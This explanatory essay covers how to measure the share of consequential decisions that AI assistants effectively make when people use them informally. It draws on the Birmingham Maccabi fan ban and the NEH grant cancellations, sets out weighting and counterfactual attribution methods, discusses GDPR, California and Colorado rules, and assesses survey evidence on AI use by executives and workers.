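# Measuring how many consequential decisions AI effectively makes through informal use

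## What does it mean for AI to make a decision that a person signs?

People in companies, courts and governments use general AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to help write memos, rulings, risk assessments and plans that go out under their own names. The assistant may have only tidied the prose, or it may have supplied the choice itself. No register records which, so nobody knows what fraction of consequential decisions (choices that materially affect people's rights, money, work, health or safety, or the course of an organisation) AI already makes in effect. People who worry about loss of human control want to know that fraction because humans could keep their positions and sign every decision while AI models take over the deciding, a slow loss of influence called gradual disempowerment. AI adoption figures cannot substitute for it because, as the online essay *A few quick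 thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, they do not separate uses that empower people from uses that disempower them.

Two decisions from 2025 show how much can hide behind a signature, and how hard it is to say afterwards what the AI contributed.

### A football ban in Birmingham

On 16 October 2025, Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group decided that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv could not attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police had pressed for the ban. After heavy public criticism, the group met again on 24 October for what its chair called "a wholly fresh consideration", and the force wrote a report for that meeting. In the report, the force cited a November 2023 match against West Ham United as Maccabi's most recent in Britain, but that match never took place.

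The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, traces the item to Copilot. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, had told the committee on 1 December that it came from "social media scraping", and on 6 January that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. On 12 January he wrote to correct himself. The MPs concluded that he had not meant to mislead them, because nobody had told him about Copilot, although some of his staff knew. A speaker in the Commons debate in Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban* said that the force was considering AI at the time but had not yet authorised it. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches.

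The match that Copilot invented probably did not change the decision, because it first appears in a document that the force wrote after the panel had decided. (The IOPC says that document underpinned the ban, which fits only if the second meeting counts as the real decision.) But the committee also found that a police letter of 10 October, six days before the ban, contained questionable claims about disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024, and that some of these came from an AI search. The force's view of Amsterdam was the "tipping point" for its recommendation, so the AI search might have affected the decision.

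However, the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), found in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that officers had already spoken to Dutch police and read official Dutch reports. Cooke also found that the oral briefing on 16 October did not repeat the letter's errors, and that confirmation bias shaped the force's assessment. The force also had intelligence that some local people were talking of arming themselves. Officers this inclined towards a ban would likely have found other support for it. The ban would probably have gone ahead without Copilot, though this is a guess.

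### Humanities grants in Washington

In early April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the US agency that funds scholarship, archives and museums, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The notices carried the name of the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald. Ruling on the resulting lawsuits in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, federal judge McMahon (2026) found that two staffers from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, had made the decision, rather than McDonald.

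New presidential orders required agencies to stop funding work on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and NEH staff had already rated the agency's grants for any connection to it. Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel, including among those staff had marked as unconnected. He put short grant descriptions into ChatGPT with a fixed prompt: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for replies that started with "Yes" or "No" and stayed under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He copied the replies into spreadsheets under the heading "DEI Rationale" and used them to draw up the cancellation lists.

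The grants with a "Yes" included an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and, as Fortune (2026) reported, a North Carolina museum's request for $349,000 to replace its heating and air conditioning. McMahon saw no evidence that either man had meaningfully reviewed the replies. The government could not name one grant that Fox had let stand because he disagreed with a "Yes". McDonald, who did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales, objected to some of them, but the two men overruled him. DOGE staff then typed his signature, which McMahon called a "fig leaf".

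In Birmingham the AI supplied one input to people who had plenty of others and already held a strong view, while in Washington it supplied the classification itself.

That contrast is real but a little too neat. A "Yes" was enough to sink a grant, since Cavanaugh testified that nothing related to DEI could go on the "keep" list. A "No" gave surprisingly little protection. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists. McMahon counted 1,057 that it flagged as DEI and cancelled on that basis alone, which leaves some 420 that went without the label, while only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. On those figures a grant without the DEI label still had roughly nine chances in ten of cancellation. ChatGPT's answer was the official ground for cancelling a great many grants and may have changed the fate of far fewer. (It could have mattered more than the arithmetic suggests if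 a long run of "No" answers would have made the two men more lenient. The record cannot settle that.)

### Informal use, formal automation and effective AI decisions

Both cases are examples of **informal use**, in which a person consults a general AI assistant and uses its output in work done under their own name, without the organisation recording AI as part of the procedure. The opposite is **formal automation**, in which an organisation deliberately installs and documents a system to make or score decisions, such as a bank's credit-scoring model. The distinction depends on whether the organisation's own account of how it decides includes the AI, regardless of scale. Fox ran one prompt over a long list of grants, much as an installed classifier would, but this was still informal use because no NEH procedure provided for ChatGPT. The agency's acting head had never heard of its role.

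AI use can be informal whether or not the employer approves of the tool. "Shadow AI" often refers to assistants that staff use without permission, as with Copilot at West Midlands Police. But if a council buys Copilot for all its staff and a planning officer asks it whether to grant a permit, that is also informal use because, under the council's procedure, the officer still makes the decision. A count of shadow AI alone would drop every time an employer bought licences, even if no decisions changed.

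Informal use includes a lot of trivial help. An **effective AI decision** is narrower. A person formally takes it, but it meets two conditions: an AI output supplied its substance, and the decision would have differed had that output differed. The AI decision share is the fraction of consequential decisions that fit this description. A decision can meet one condition without meeting the other. The grant cancellations easily meet the first, but only an unknown number of them meet the second. The football ban probably meets neither, although the claims about Amsterdam leave room for doubt.

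Saying that AI "effectively" made a decision describes how the decision came about and doesn't change who is responsible for it. The government argued in court that any discrimination in the labels was ChatGPT's doing, but McMahon rejected this because DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Ascher (2026) takes the main lesson to be that language models are tools, even if it is tempting to treat them as decision-makers. That seems right as law, and it is compatible with the tool having supplied the substance of the decision. An official who approves an output without a review that could change it (rubber-stamping) is fully answerable for the decision, despite not having worked it out in any useful sense.

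### A ladder of involvement

Between no AI and a rubber stamp there are many stages. Take a housing officer who has to decide whether a family qualifies for emergency accommodation. In rough order of how much the assistant contributes, the officer might use it for:

1. Looking up a fact: what is the income limit?
2. Polishing wording: the officer has written the refusal and wants it in plainer English.
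3. Drafting reasons for a choice already made: the officer has settled on refusal and asks for a justification.
4. Proposing options: the officer asks what the council could do for this family, then picks from the list.
5. Recommending one: the officer asks which option to take, and weighs the answer.
6. Having the recommendation pasted in unchanged: the answer becomes the decision letter.

The AI's influence on the outcome doesn't rise steadily from one to six. A wrong income limit can turn an approval into a denial, while a pasted recommendation may match what the officer would have done anyway. Proposing options can influence the outcome more than it seems to, because the officer never considers what the assistant left off the list, and nobody later notices the gap. Drafting reasons is the easiest of the six to misjudge. People often discover that they have no reasons for a choice when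 they try to write them out, and an assistant that produces fluent reasons on demand removes that check, even though drafting seems harmless because the choice comes first.

Much of the argument over ChatGPT in the NEH case was about where on this ladder Fox stood. He called its answers an "intermediary step" and said he used it to highlight why a grant might relate to DEI, which would put him near looking things up or drafting reasons. McMahon found that DOGE had adopted the answers wholesale, which is the top of the ladder. The two accounts involve the same prompts but differ on whether anyone ever disagreed with an answer, which can't be determined from the prompts.

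### Why official counts miss these decisions

US federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI use cases. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) note in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* that the requirement exempts the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and national-security uses, and that auditors have found agencies' inventories incomplete or inaccurate. Procurement disclosures and official statements capture formal adoption better than day-to-day use.

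An inventory counts systems rather than decisions, and filling those gaps would not fix this more basic problem. An agency that gives all its staff an AI assistant might add one entry, which would be the same whether they used it to fix commas or to choose which benefit claims to refuse. If a staff member instead uses an assistant through a web browser, the inventory gains no entry.

Case files don't show AI's role either, because they list whoever signs as the author. When the plaintiffs first asked how NEH had chosen the grants, the government produced 27 documents as the official record, none of which mentioned AI. The prompts surfaced only after the judge ordered a fuller search, which brought in about 3,700 more documents. Fox and Cavanaugh then gave sworn testimony, and ACLS (the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs) has published the transcripts. In Birmingham,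 uncovering AI's role took a parliamentary inquiry and an inspection with 20 interviews.

Such cases are also a skewed sample. Journalists and MPs pursued the West Ham match because they could check that it was false, and grant holders sued because they had lost money. If Copilot had returned a real match, the report would have attracted far less suspicion. Known scandals therefore show that informal use reaches consequential decisions, but they provide almost no evidence of how often it does.

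A duty to declare AI use would help. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the police inspectorate wants guidance under which members of safety advisory groups would declare where they have used AI tools and would have a human check the output. But a declaration depends on people knowing that AI was used and admitting it, and in Birmingham the chief constable did not know it had been used.

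### Three kinds of evidence

Without a register of the decisions AI effectively makes, researchers have to estimate their number from surveys, usage records and text. Each source covers a different part of the process between prompting the AI and signing the decision. None shows what the person would have done without the AI. Finding that out requires experiments that vary the AI's output and record what people choose.

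Surveys are the most direct of the three methods. Researchers ask people whether they use AI at work, for which tasks, and how much they change what it gives them. Surveys can cover use on any device or account, approved or not, and only in surveys do researchers ask people what they were trying to do. But the results depend on how candid and well informed the respondents are. If a pollster had asked Guildford in December 2025 whether his force used AI, he would have said no and believed it. McDonald would have given the same sincere answer about the grants.

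Usage records are the logs that AI companies, employers and security software keep of what people do with the tools. Fox's spreadsheet, which puts prompts and replies side by side, is in effect a small usage log. It shows the strength of this evidence, which is that it preserves the exact question and answer without relying on memory. But a log usually doesn't show why someone asked a question or what they did with the reply. "Does this relate to DEI?" looks the same from a student writing an essay as from an official with a cancellation list. Outsiders also rarely see these logs because, as Atkinson and O'Bryan note, they often require insider access or the government's own say-so.

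Anyone can download a ministry's notices or a court's rulings and use software to estimate how much of the wording came from a model, as Atkinson and O'Bryan did with more than 3,000 public documents from US and Chinese government-related sources. But these estimates don't show whether a model influenced the decision. A detector may flag a letter whose author made the decision alone and asked for help with the English. Atkinson and O'Bryan list distinguishing drafting from editing or summarising among the improvements their method still needs. A detector can also miss a model's rationales when the final text leaves them out. The NEH termination letter that McMahon reproduces gives the agency's priorities and the president's agenda as its grounds and includes none of ChatGPT's one-line rationales, so even a perfect detector would not have found them there.

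## How can the share be defined so that it can be counted?

Decisions differ enormously in how much they matter and in how much an AI contributed to them, so an estimate of the AI decision share needs a rule for adding them up. Give each decision a weight *w* for its importance, and a number *a* between 0 and 1 for the part of its substance that came from AI. The share is then

S = Σ(w·a) / Σ(w)

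where Σ means the sum over all the consequential decisions in question. If every decision has the same weight, S is a plain average.

Suppose a council takes 1,000 routine decisions a year, each with a weight of 1, and 10 major ones, each with a weight of 100. AI accounts for 20% of the routine decisions and 2% of the major ones. By count, AI's share is (200 + 0.2) / 1,010, or 19.8%. By weight, it is (200 + 20) / 2,000, or 11%. If *w* is a decision's weight and *a* is AI's contribution to it, the weighted share equals mean(*a*) + cov(*w*, *a*) / mean(*w*), so the two figures match only when weight and AI's contribution are uncorrelated.

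The two figures also react differently to change. If AI takes over one of the ten major decisions completely, the weighted share rises from 11% to 15.9%, but someone who tracked only the share by count would miss the change, because that share rises only from 19.8% to 19.9%.

### One decision or a thousand?

The cancellation of the humanities grants could count as one decision, to cut whatever did not fit the new priorities, or as about 1,477 decisions, one per grant. Two officials made the single decision with little help from ChatGPT, so its labels matter only if each grant counts as a separate decision.

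Hiring shows how far the choice can move the result. Say 200 people apply for a job, an assistant cuts the list to 10, and a manager interviews those 10 and picks one. If the appointment is the only decision, a human made it. If every applicant's result is a decision, the assistant settled 190 out of 200, or 95%. (Most of the 190 would have missed out anyway, because there was only one job. That is a problem for attribution, which comes below.)

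A workable rule is to count one decision for each person or organisation whose outcome it settles, such as one per grant, applicant or patient. Case files are usually organised this way. The rule fails for choices about an organisation's own course, such as closing a depot, because they affect many people at once. Each of these can count as one decision, counted when someone with authority commits the organisation, and can be weighted by the number of people it affects.

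### Choosing the weights

Analysts could weight decisions by money, by the number of people affected or by how hard the result is to undo. These weightings can give very different results. For example, a council may spend more on a road salt contract than on emergency housing, but a family wrongly refused housing may have to sleep outside.

The weight of 100 in the example was arbitrary. With a weight of 10 for each major decision, the share is 18.4%, and with a weight of 1,000 it is 3.6%. An analyst who picked the weights after seeing the data could get almost any figure between 2% and 20%. It is safer to choose a few sets of weights in advance and report the share under each, along with the count.

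Weights affect sampling too. A random sample of 100 of the council's 1,010 decisions would contain none of the ten major ones about a third of the time, although those ten carry half the total weight. Researchers therefore need to sample major decisions separately.

### What did the AI contribute?

The hardest number to fill in is *a*. An analyst could ask who wrote the words, who chose the option, or whether the outcome would have changed if the AI had answered differently. In each row, the housing officer refuses the same family emergency accommodation, but the three tests give different results.

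| What the officer did | AI wrote the words | AI chose the option | A different answer would have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided to refuse, then had the assistant write the letter | Yes | No | No |
| Asked for the income limit, got a figure that was too low, and refused because of it | No | No | Yes |
| Asked what to do and adopted the advice to refuse, but would have overruled advice to accept | No | Yes | No |
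| Pasted in the assistant's recommendation without checking it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Checking who wrote the words is easiest but least informative. Asking whether a different answer from the AI would have changed the outcome comes closest to what people mean when they worry about control. An effective AI decision has to pass that test, so the first and third rows don't count and the last one does. The case of the wrong income limit is less clear because the officer applied the rule personally, but it still seems right to include it, since the refusal depended entirely on the AI's figure.

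Nobody can observe what would have happened in a single case if the advice had been different, but experiments can estimate it for a group. For example, officers might refuse 70% of borderline families when the assistant recommends refusal, and 40% of similar families when it recommends acceptance. If no officer does the opposite of the advice out of contrariness, the advice would determine the outcome in 30% of cases. That 30-point gap is the pass-through, and it can serve as the average *a* for decisions of that kind.

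Asking whether the outcome would have changed if the AI had answered differently is not the same as asking whether it would have changed if there had been no AI. An officer who always follows the assistant might also have refused this family when working alone. Removing the assistant would then change nothing, but the assistant could still have reversed the outcome by answering differently. A researcher studying whether AI makes decisions better or worse would compare against no AI. For control, the first question is the relevant one, because it shows whose answer the outcome depended on.

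### Where the law draws the line

Lawmakers and judges face the same attribution problem, because some rights to an explanation or an appeal apply only when a decision was automated enough. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If "solely" is read literally, a human signature would take almost any decision outside the article.

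*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice judgment better known as the SCHUFA ruling, closed part of that gap. A lender had turned a woman down after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions. The court held that the credit score is itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the score would count only as preparation, and the woman could not find out how it worked, because SCHUFA would have no duty to tell her and the lender generally would not know.

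The court relied on a German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that this factual finding is what makes the score a decision. So the European test depends partly on how often people act on an output, which researchers can measure. This test is slightly weaker than the counterfactual test, because a bank might have refused the same people for its own reasons. It is also uncertain how far the ruling applies beyond scores that an agency sells to lenders, for example to an officer's chat with a general assistant, where no such agency is involved.

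Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed to rewrite it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft among the member states appeared to drop the rewrite, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 but still had to negotiate the final law with the EU's other institutions, White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing text applies until that process ends.

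California uses a narrower definition. Its privacy regulator, the CPPA, first proposed to cover technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions. One example in the proposal, quoted by SHRM, an association for human resources staff, was a score that a reviewer uses as "a primary factor". After businesses and others commented, the agency changed "facilitate" to "replace". The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses an output to decide without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, considers it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions, such as those on lending, housing or jobs, must comply by 1 January 2027.

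Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* warns that companies may claim human monitoring that exists in name only. On paper, the definition excludes a pure rubber stamp. But a company can easily document a reviewer's training and authority, while it is much harder for an outsider to tell whether the reviewer looked at anything besides the AI's output. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests testing reviewers with planted cases that they ought to flag. A commenter on the essay replied that this would mostly catch the failures that testers expect, and would miss institutions that have reasons not to act on flagged problems.

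Colorado's definition is wider. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision about a person in areas such as lending, jobs, housing and public benefits. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must also affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, recommending or narrowing the options. These requirements resemble the two conditions for an effective AI decision, although Colorado also accepts "meaningfully altering" how someone decides, which is a looser test than changing the result. The statute replaced the state's 2024 AI Act, repealed on 14 May 2026, and takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted at the time.

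The Colorado law will require businesses to keep records for three years and to tell a person, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, what part the technology played. That would create something like the missing register, but mostly for formal automation. The law exempts tools used solely to summarise, translate or draft material for human review. It also exempts chatbots that answer consumers' questions, if nobody intends them for consequential decisions and their usage policies forbid that use. The exemption might not hold if an employee asks a chatbot for a verdict anyway, because the employee presumably intends it for a decision. Even then, an employer that doesn't know about the conversation can hardly disclose it.

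A bank's loan officers might paste applications into an assistant, glance at the file and follow the recommendation 95% of the time. Under the European court's reasoning, the recommendation would probably count as a decision, if that reasoning extends to general assistants at all. In California, whether it counts depends on whether a glance amounts to reviewing other relevant information. In Colorado, it would probably count because it affects outcomes. So the bank could report very different numbers of AI decisions in different places without changing how it lends. The number of legal notices will also jump in 2027 simply because the American rules start to apply.

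### When a group decides

The formula treats each decision as a single unit, but boards, courts and safety panels often decide by vote. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) analyse such decisions using social choice theory, the mathematics of how individual preferences combine into a group's choice. Their basic unit is the **decisive coalition**, a set of participants whose agreement is enough to fix the outcome. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any member would stop it being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains that people might lose their agency without any clear, dramatic moment, which is a reason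 to want measures that can show a gradual loss.

On a panel of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. There are ten such coalitions, all human, and each member belongs to six. Suppose three members start copying the same AI assistant's advice in every case. If the assistant counts as a participant, it is now a minimal decisive coalition by itself, and the other two members belong to none. The assistant supplies 60% of the votes and determines every decision, but the minutes still show five human votes.

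This comes close to what Moon and Boudreaux identify as the end state of lost agency, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. The three members could still leave this state by reading the files themselves. Whether such shifts become irreversible is a separate question. The example assumes that the members defer completely and that the assistant gives them all the same answer. If each member independently follows the advice four times in five, all three follow it in only about half of cases.

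Even when only two members of a five-person panel defer to the assistant, its advice often decides the outcome. If the other three vote independently and are equally likely to go either way, the advice is decisive unless all three agree, which works out to 75% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a single member of an ordinary five-person panel is decisive 37.5% of the time. Real colleagues tend to agree more often than they would by chance, which lowers both figures.

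For high-stakes fields, Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions. Counting humans would not flag the panel above, because all five members are human. To cover informal use, a threshold would have to depend on how members arrive at their votes.

AI can reduce human agency by replacing human deciders or by gaining decision-making power itself. It can also do so by shaping which alternatives reach the people who decide, which Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control. If an assistant cuts twelve bids to three, nine bidders have lost before the panel votes, even though the vote may be entirely human and every minimal coalition may stay intact.

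The order of votes can matter as much as the shortlist. Suppose five members must choose between contractors A, B and C. Two prefer A to B to C, two prefer B to C to A, and one prefers C to A to B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the panel votes on two contractors first and then votes between the winner and the third, the contractor left for the second vote always wins. A chair who asks an assistant to draft the agenda, and keeps the order it proposes, has let the assistant pick the contractor, although all five members voted for what they wanted. Circular preferences like these may be rare, but shortlists are common. A count of effective AI decisions therefore has to include cases where a different shortlist or voting order would have changed the result, even if no one on the panel asked an assistant how to vote.

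## What do people say about using AI to decide, and can the answers be trusted?

Surveys conflict on how often business leaders let AI decide. In 2026 the software company Confluent published *Quick Thinking 2.0*, a survey of 200 British chief executives, founders and other top managers. It reports that 62% of them use AI to make their decisions. The press release, which ran as Finance Derivative's *UK bosses can't make decisions without AI*, makes the stronger claim that the same 62% use it for "the majority of their decisions".

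*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. In a typical working week, 28% of the executives did not use AI at all, and another 41% used it for an hour at most. After a talk by Nicholas Bloom, one of the economists on the study, the workplace research and media company Charter reported that 69% used AI for less than an hour a week and 28% did not use it, but the 69% already includes the 28%.

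### Can both surveys be right?

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because time spent using AI is a poor measure of how many decisions it influences. An executive who uses an AI assistant for half an hour a week, at three minutes a question, can consult it on ten decisions, which might be most of the important ones they make that week.

In Britain, 25% of the executives in the larger survey did not use AI at all. For 62% of all British executives to use it for most of their decisions, more than four in five users would have to do so. That is hard to believe when the average British respondent used AI for 1.4 hours a week.

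Much of the gap probably comes from who answered. Bloom's co-authors work with central banks, whose staff and partners phone firms, confirm each person's position and then invite them to an online panel. Participants in the American and British panels are not paid. Yotzov and colleagues count this as an advantage, because paid online surveys of hard-to-reach groups can attract impostors, who made up as many as 80% of respondents in one earlier study. The market research agency 3Gem ran Confluent's survey, according to Wilkins's *Study Finds That Execs Are Already Outsourcing Their Thinking to AI*. Confluent did not state in its announcement how 3Gem found its 200 leaders or checked who they were. Decision Marketing's trade report, *British bosses now ask AI whether they should use AI*, applies the 62% figure to businesses that have already adopted AI. If that is right, the survey left out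 many of the non-users, and most of the contradiction disappears.

Confluent also found that 85% of the leaders were looking to hire a dedicated data streaming engineer. Most British companies have no use for such a specialist, so this result too suggests an unusual sample. Either 3Gem reached very technical firms or the respondents tended to agree with whatever they were asked. Random error matters much less, since with 200 respondents it is about seven percentage points either way.

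The wording is also loose enough that someone who asks for a summary before each meeting could honestly claim to use AI to make most decisions. In the same survey, 59% said they still frequently rely on gut instinct, so at least 21% must have given both answers. The 62% therefore can't all be leaders who have handed their decisions over to AI.

Confluent also sells data streaming software, which moves data between systems as it arrives. Its press release reports that 91% of leaders would feel more confident using AI if it used real-time data. A sponsor's interest influences which questions the agency asks and which answers make the headline, though it doesn't make a number false.

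The central bank panels are the better guide to how many executives use AI, but about 64% of the British respondents are finance chiefs, who use AI less than chief executives do. The results are also going out of date quickly. In Britain, the share of executives who did not use AI fell from 45% to 25% in less than a year, and average use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. Both figures have probably changed further by late 2026.

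### How the question moves the answer

Commercial surveys of AI and decisions have produced figures from 3% to nearly 90%. The high figure comes from SAS, a software company, which surveyed 2,700 "decision-makers" in 28 countries. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reported that nearly 90% of them said AI agents play some decision-making role in their organisation. That would include a company where a single agent makes one trivial choice.

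The low figure comes from Resume Now, a CV-writing service, which surveyed 1,006 employed Americans in June 2026. Human Resources Director's *No AI takeover* (2026) reports that only 3% turn to AI first when making a decision at work, while 74% start with their own judgement and 23% with a colleague or manager. For urgent, high-stakes decisions, 7% would rely on AI. But someone who thinks for a minute, asks ChatGPT and then does what it recommends has still started with their own judgement. Both figures could therefore describe the same workplace, and neither comes close to measuring the share of decisions that AI effectively makes.

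Surveys that ask roughly whether people favor AI over colleagues get widely different answers. Resume Now found that 28% of workers would follow AI over a coworker when the two conflict. Confluent found that 46% of the British leaders it surveyed rely more on AI than on colleagues' advice. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports that in 2025 the business software company SAP found that 74% of executives trust AI over colleagues or friends for business advice. Executives may rely on AI more than other staff do, but these results can't establish that, because the three companies surveyed different groups and worded their questions differently.

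### Who trusts AI over their own judgement?

In August 2026, Charter surveyed 5,002 American office workers at companies with at least 100 employees. It asked people of different rank the same questions, so their answers can be compared directly. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reports that 32.8% of executives and 34.8% of managers trust AI more than their own judgement, against 16.3% of other staff. With 503 executives and 1,547 managers in the sample, random error could easily account for the two-point difference between those groups, but not for the difference between them and other staff.

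Executives were also 3.3 times as likely as workers to use outputs they doubt, Charter's Brian Elliott told Batchelder. Yet 81% of executives said they always or usually fact-check AI output before using it, compared with 71% of workers. Elliott's explanation is that executives are less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake. He also thinks AI suits executives because it is good at summaries, which are much of what leaders need, while workers deal with specifics, where its shortcomings show.

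The ratio of 3.3 is hard to interpret without the rates behind it. It could mean that 3% of workers and about 10% of executives use outputs they doubt, or that 20% of workers and 66% of executives do. An executive can also use a doubtful output without following it, for example by pasting a shaky market estimate into a slide and then ignoring it.

Everyone in Charter's sample already used AI at work, so the percentages don't apply to all executives or all workers. If 72% of executives use AI, as in the central bank surveys, then 32.8% of users is about 24% of all executives. This conversion is rough because the surveys cover different countries and times.

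More basically, Peck points out that Charter measured executives' trust in AI but not whether they follow its advice on consequential decisions. Executives can trust AI over their own judgement but rarely consult it, or adopt its answer despite distrusting it because a memo is due. To estimate how many decisions AI effectively makes, a researcher would also need to know how often people consult it about a decision, how often it disagrees with them, and what they do when it does.

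The difference by rank would still matter if it carried over to behaviour. Executives make many of the most important decisions, so if they defer to AI more than their staff do, AI's share of decisions will be higher when weighted by importance than in a plain count. But data on time spent using AI don't suggest that executives defer more. Yotzov and colleagues found that American employees average 1.8 hours a week, slightly more than executives.

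### How many people use AI at work at all?

The number of workers who use AI is a useful starting point, although workers who never use it can still sign decisions that a colleague prepared with it. The European Central Bank surveys about 20,000 people a month in 11 euro area countries. Among workers, AI use rose from 26% in 2024 to 41% in 2025 and 52% in 2026, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). Users work with it on about three days a week. Because the bank asks the same kind of question over time, its survey gives much better evidence of a trend than unconnected commercial polls do, but it doesn't measure decisions.

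Surveys of firms are less consistent. In the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, completed by spring 2025, about one business in six used AI, while 61% of firms on the Bank of England's panel did at around the same time. The government weighted its results to match the mix of British businesses, most of which are tiny. The Bank's panel covers firms with at least ten employees and gives larger employers more weight. In slides presented in June 2026, Yotzov and colleagues make the general point that survey results depend on the question, the timing, which firms are asked, and who in the firm answers.

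The government also acknowledges that its survey gives no insight into shadow AI. A firm's owner can report the software the firm has bought but may not know what staff open in a browser. An owner can also overestimate use, because staff may ignore what the firm provides. WalkMe, which sells software to help staff use other software, surveyed 3,750 executives and employees. According to Dallas Express' *Executives Love AI, Workers Don’t* (2026), 54% of employees had bypassed their company's AI tools to do a task by hand in the past 30 days.

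### Reviews, promotions and dismissals

Decisions about staff are consequential, and several companies have asked managers about them. The most widely quoted survey, by another CV-writing service, Resume Builder, questioned 1,342 American managers in 2025. *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* puts AI use at 78% for decisions about raises, 77% for promotions, 66% for layoffs and 64% for terminations.

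HR Dive's account makes clear that these are percentages of managers who use AI. About six in ten managers use it at work, and 94% of those use it for decisions about the people who report to them. If the 64% refers to all AI users, about 38% of managers have used AI in deciding on a dismissal; if it refers only to that 94%, the figure is about 36%. Wilkins cites a 2025 report that 64% of "business leaders" consult AI about terminations, which looks like the same number without the restriction to AI users.

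Resume Builder also found that about one manager in five lets AI make decisions without human input "all of the time" or "often". *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025), by employment lawyers at Law and the Workplace, introduces the results with the words "if a recent survey is to be believed". That caution seems right, because a manager could say yes after letting AI schedule the week's shifts, and "often" could mean twice a month. If the answer is accurate for even one manager in twenty, many employees' pay or jobs still depend on unreviewed AI output.

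Newer surveys have not settled the question. HiBob, which sells HR software, put AI's involvement at 50% for pay rises, 51% for promotions, 64% for performance ratings and 42% for redundancies, as reported in The Global Recruiter's *Workers Passed Over for Promotion Reconsidered After AI Use* (2026). These are almost certainly percentages of respondents, not of decisions. Some of this involvement will also be formal automation rather than informal use, since HR software increasingly has AI built in.

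HiBob asked whether the outcome changed, which most surveys don't ask. Of the HR professionals who use AI to review decisions about staff, 57% said it had prompted them to reconsider an employee passed over for promotion, and 40% reported a more favourable final decision on a promotion. This comes closer to measuring decisions effectively made by AI than any question about use or trust. However, HiBob publicised only the changes that helped employees. Where a firm has a fixed number of promotions, helping one candidate means another loses out.

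The education app company Headway found that 33% of 1,000 managers had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review. TechRadar's *How would you feel if AI wrote your performance review* compares this with 41% in a similar survey a year earlier. The earlier question covered drafting or revising a review, and a change in wording or sample could easily account for the eight-point difference, so the two figures don't establish a decline. Both questions are also about writing, so they may count managers who had already settled on a rating and only wanted help with the phrasing.

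### Who hides their use, and who exaggerates it?

People may also give survey answers they know are wrong. *Executives Are Twice As Likely As Workers To Trust AI* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 36% of AI users in Charter's survey had hidden their use from a manager, colleague or client, most often because they feared looking incompetent. The survey would have missed anyone who also hides AI use from pollsters, because they would have told Charter they didn't use AI and so been left out of the sample.

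*Underreporting of AI Use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026) asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers' use, to detect whether students were hiding their own use from the researchers. People embarrassed about their own behaviour often feel freer to describe what others do. If the students were typical of their peers and everyone answered accurately, the two figures should match, but the figure for peers was about 30 points higher.

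Shame is one explanation, and the researchers favour it. Kale told KQED that students don't want their peers to see them as dishonest or unable to do the work. But students may also overestimate how much others use AI, perhaps because a classmate who pastes in a chatbot's essay is more memorable than one who writes their own. The 30-point gap is the sum of the two errors:

gap = use that students hide + use that they wrongly attribute to peers

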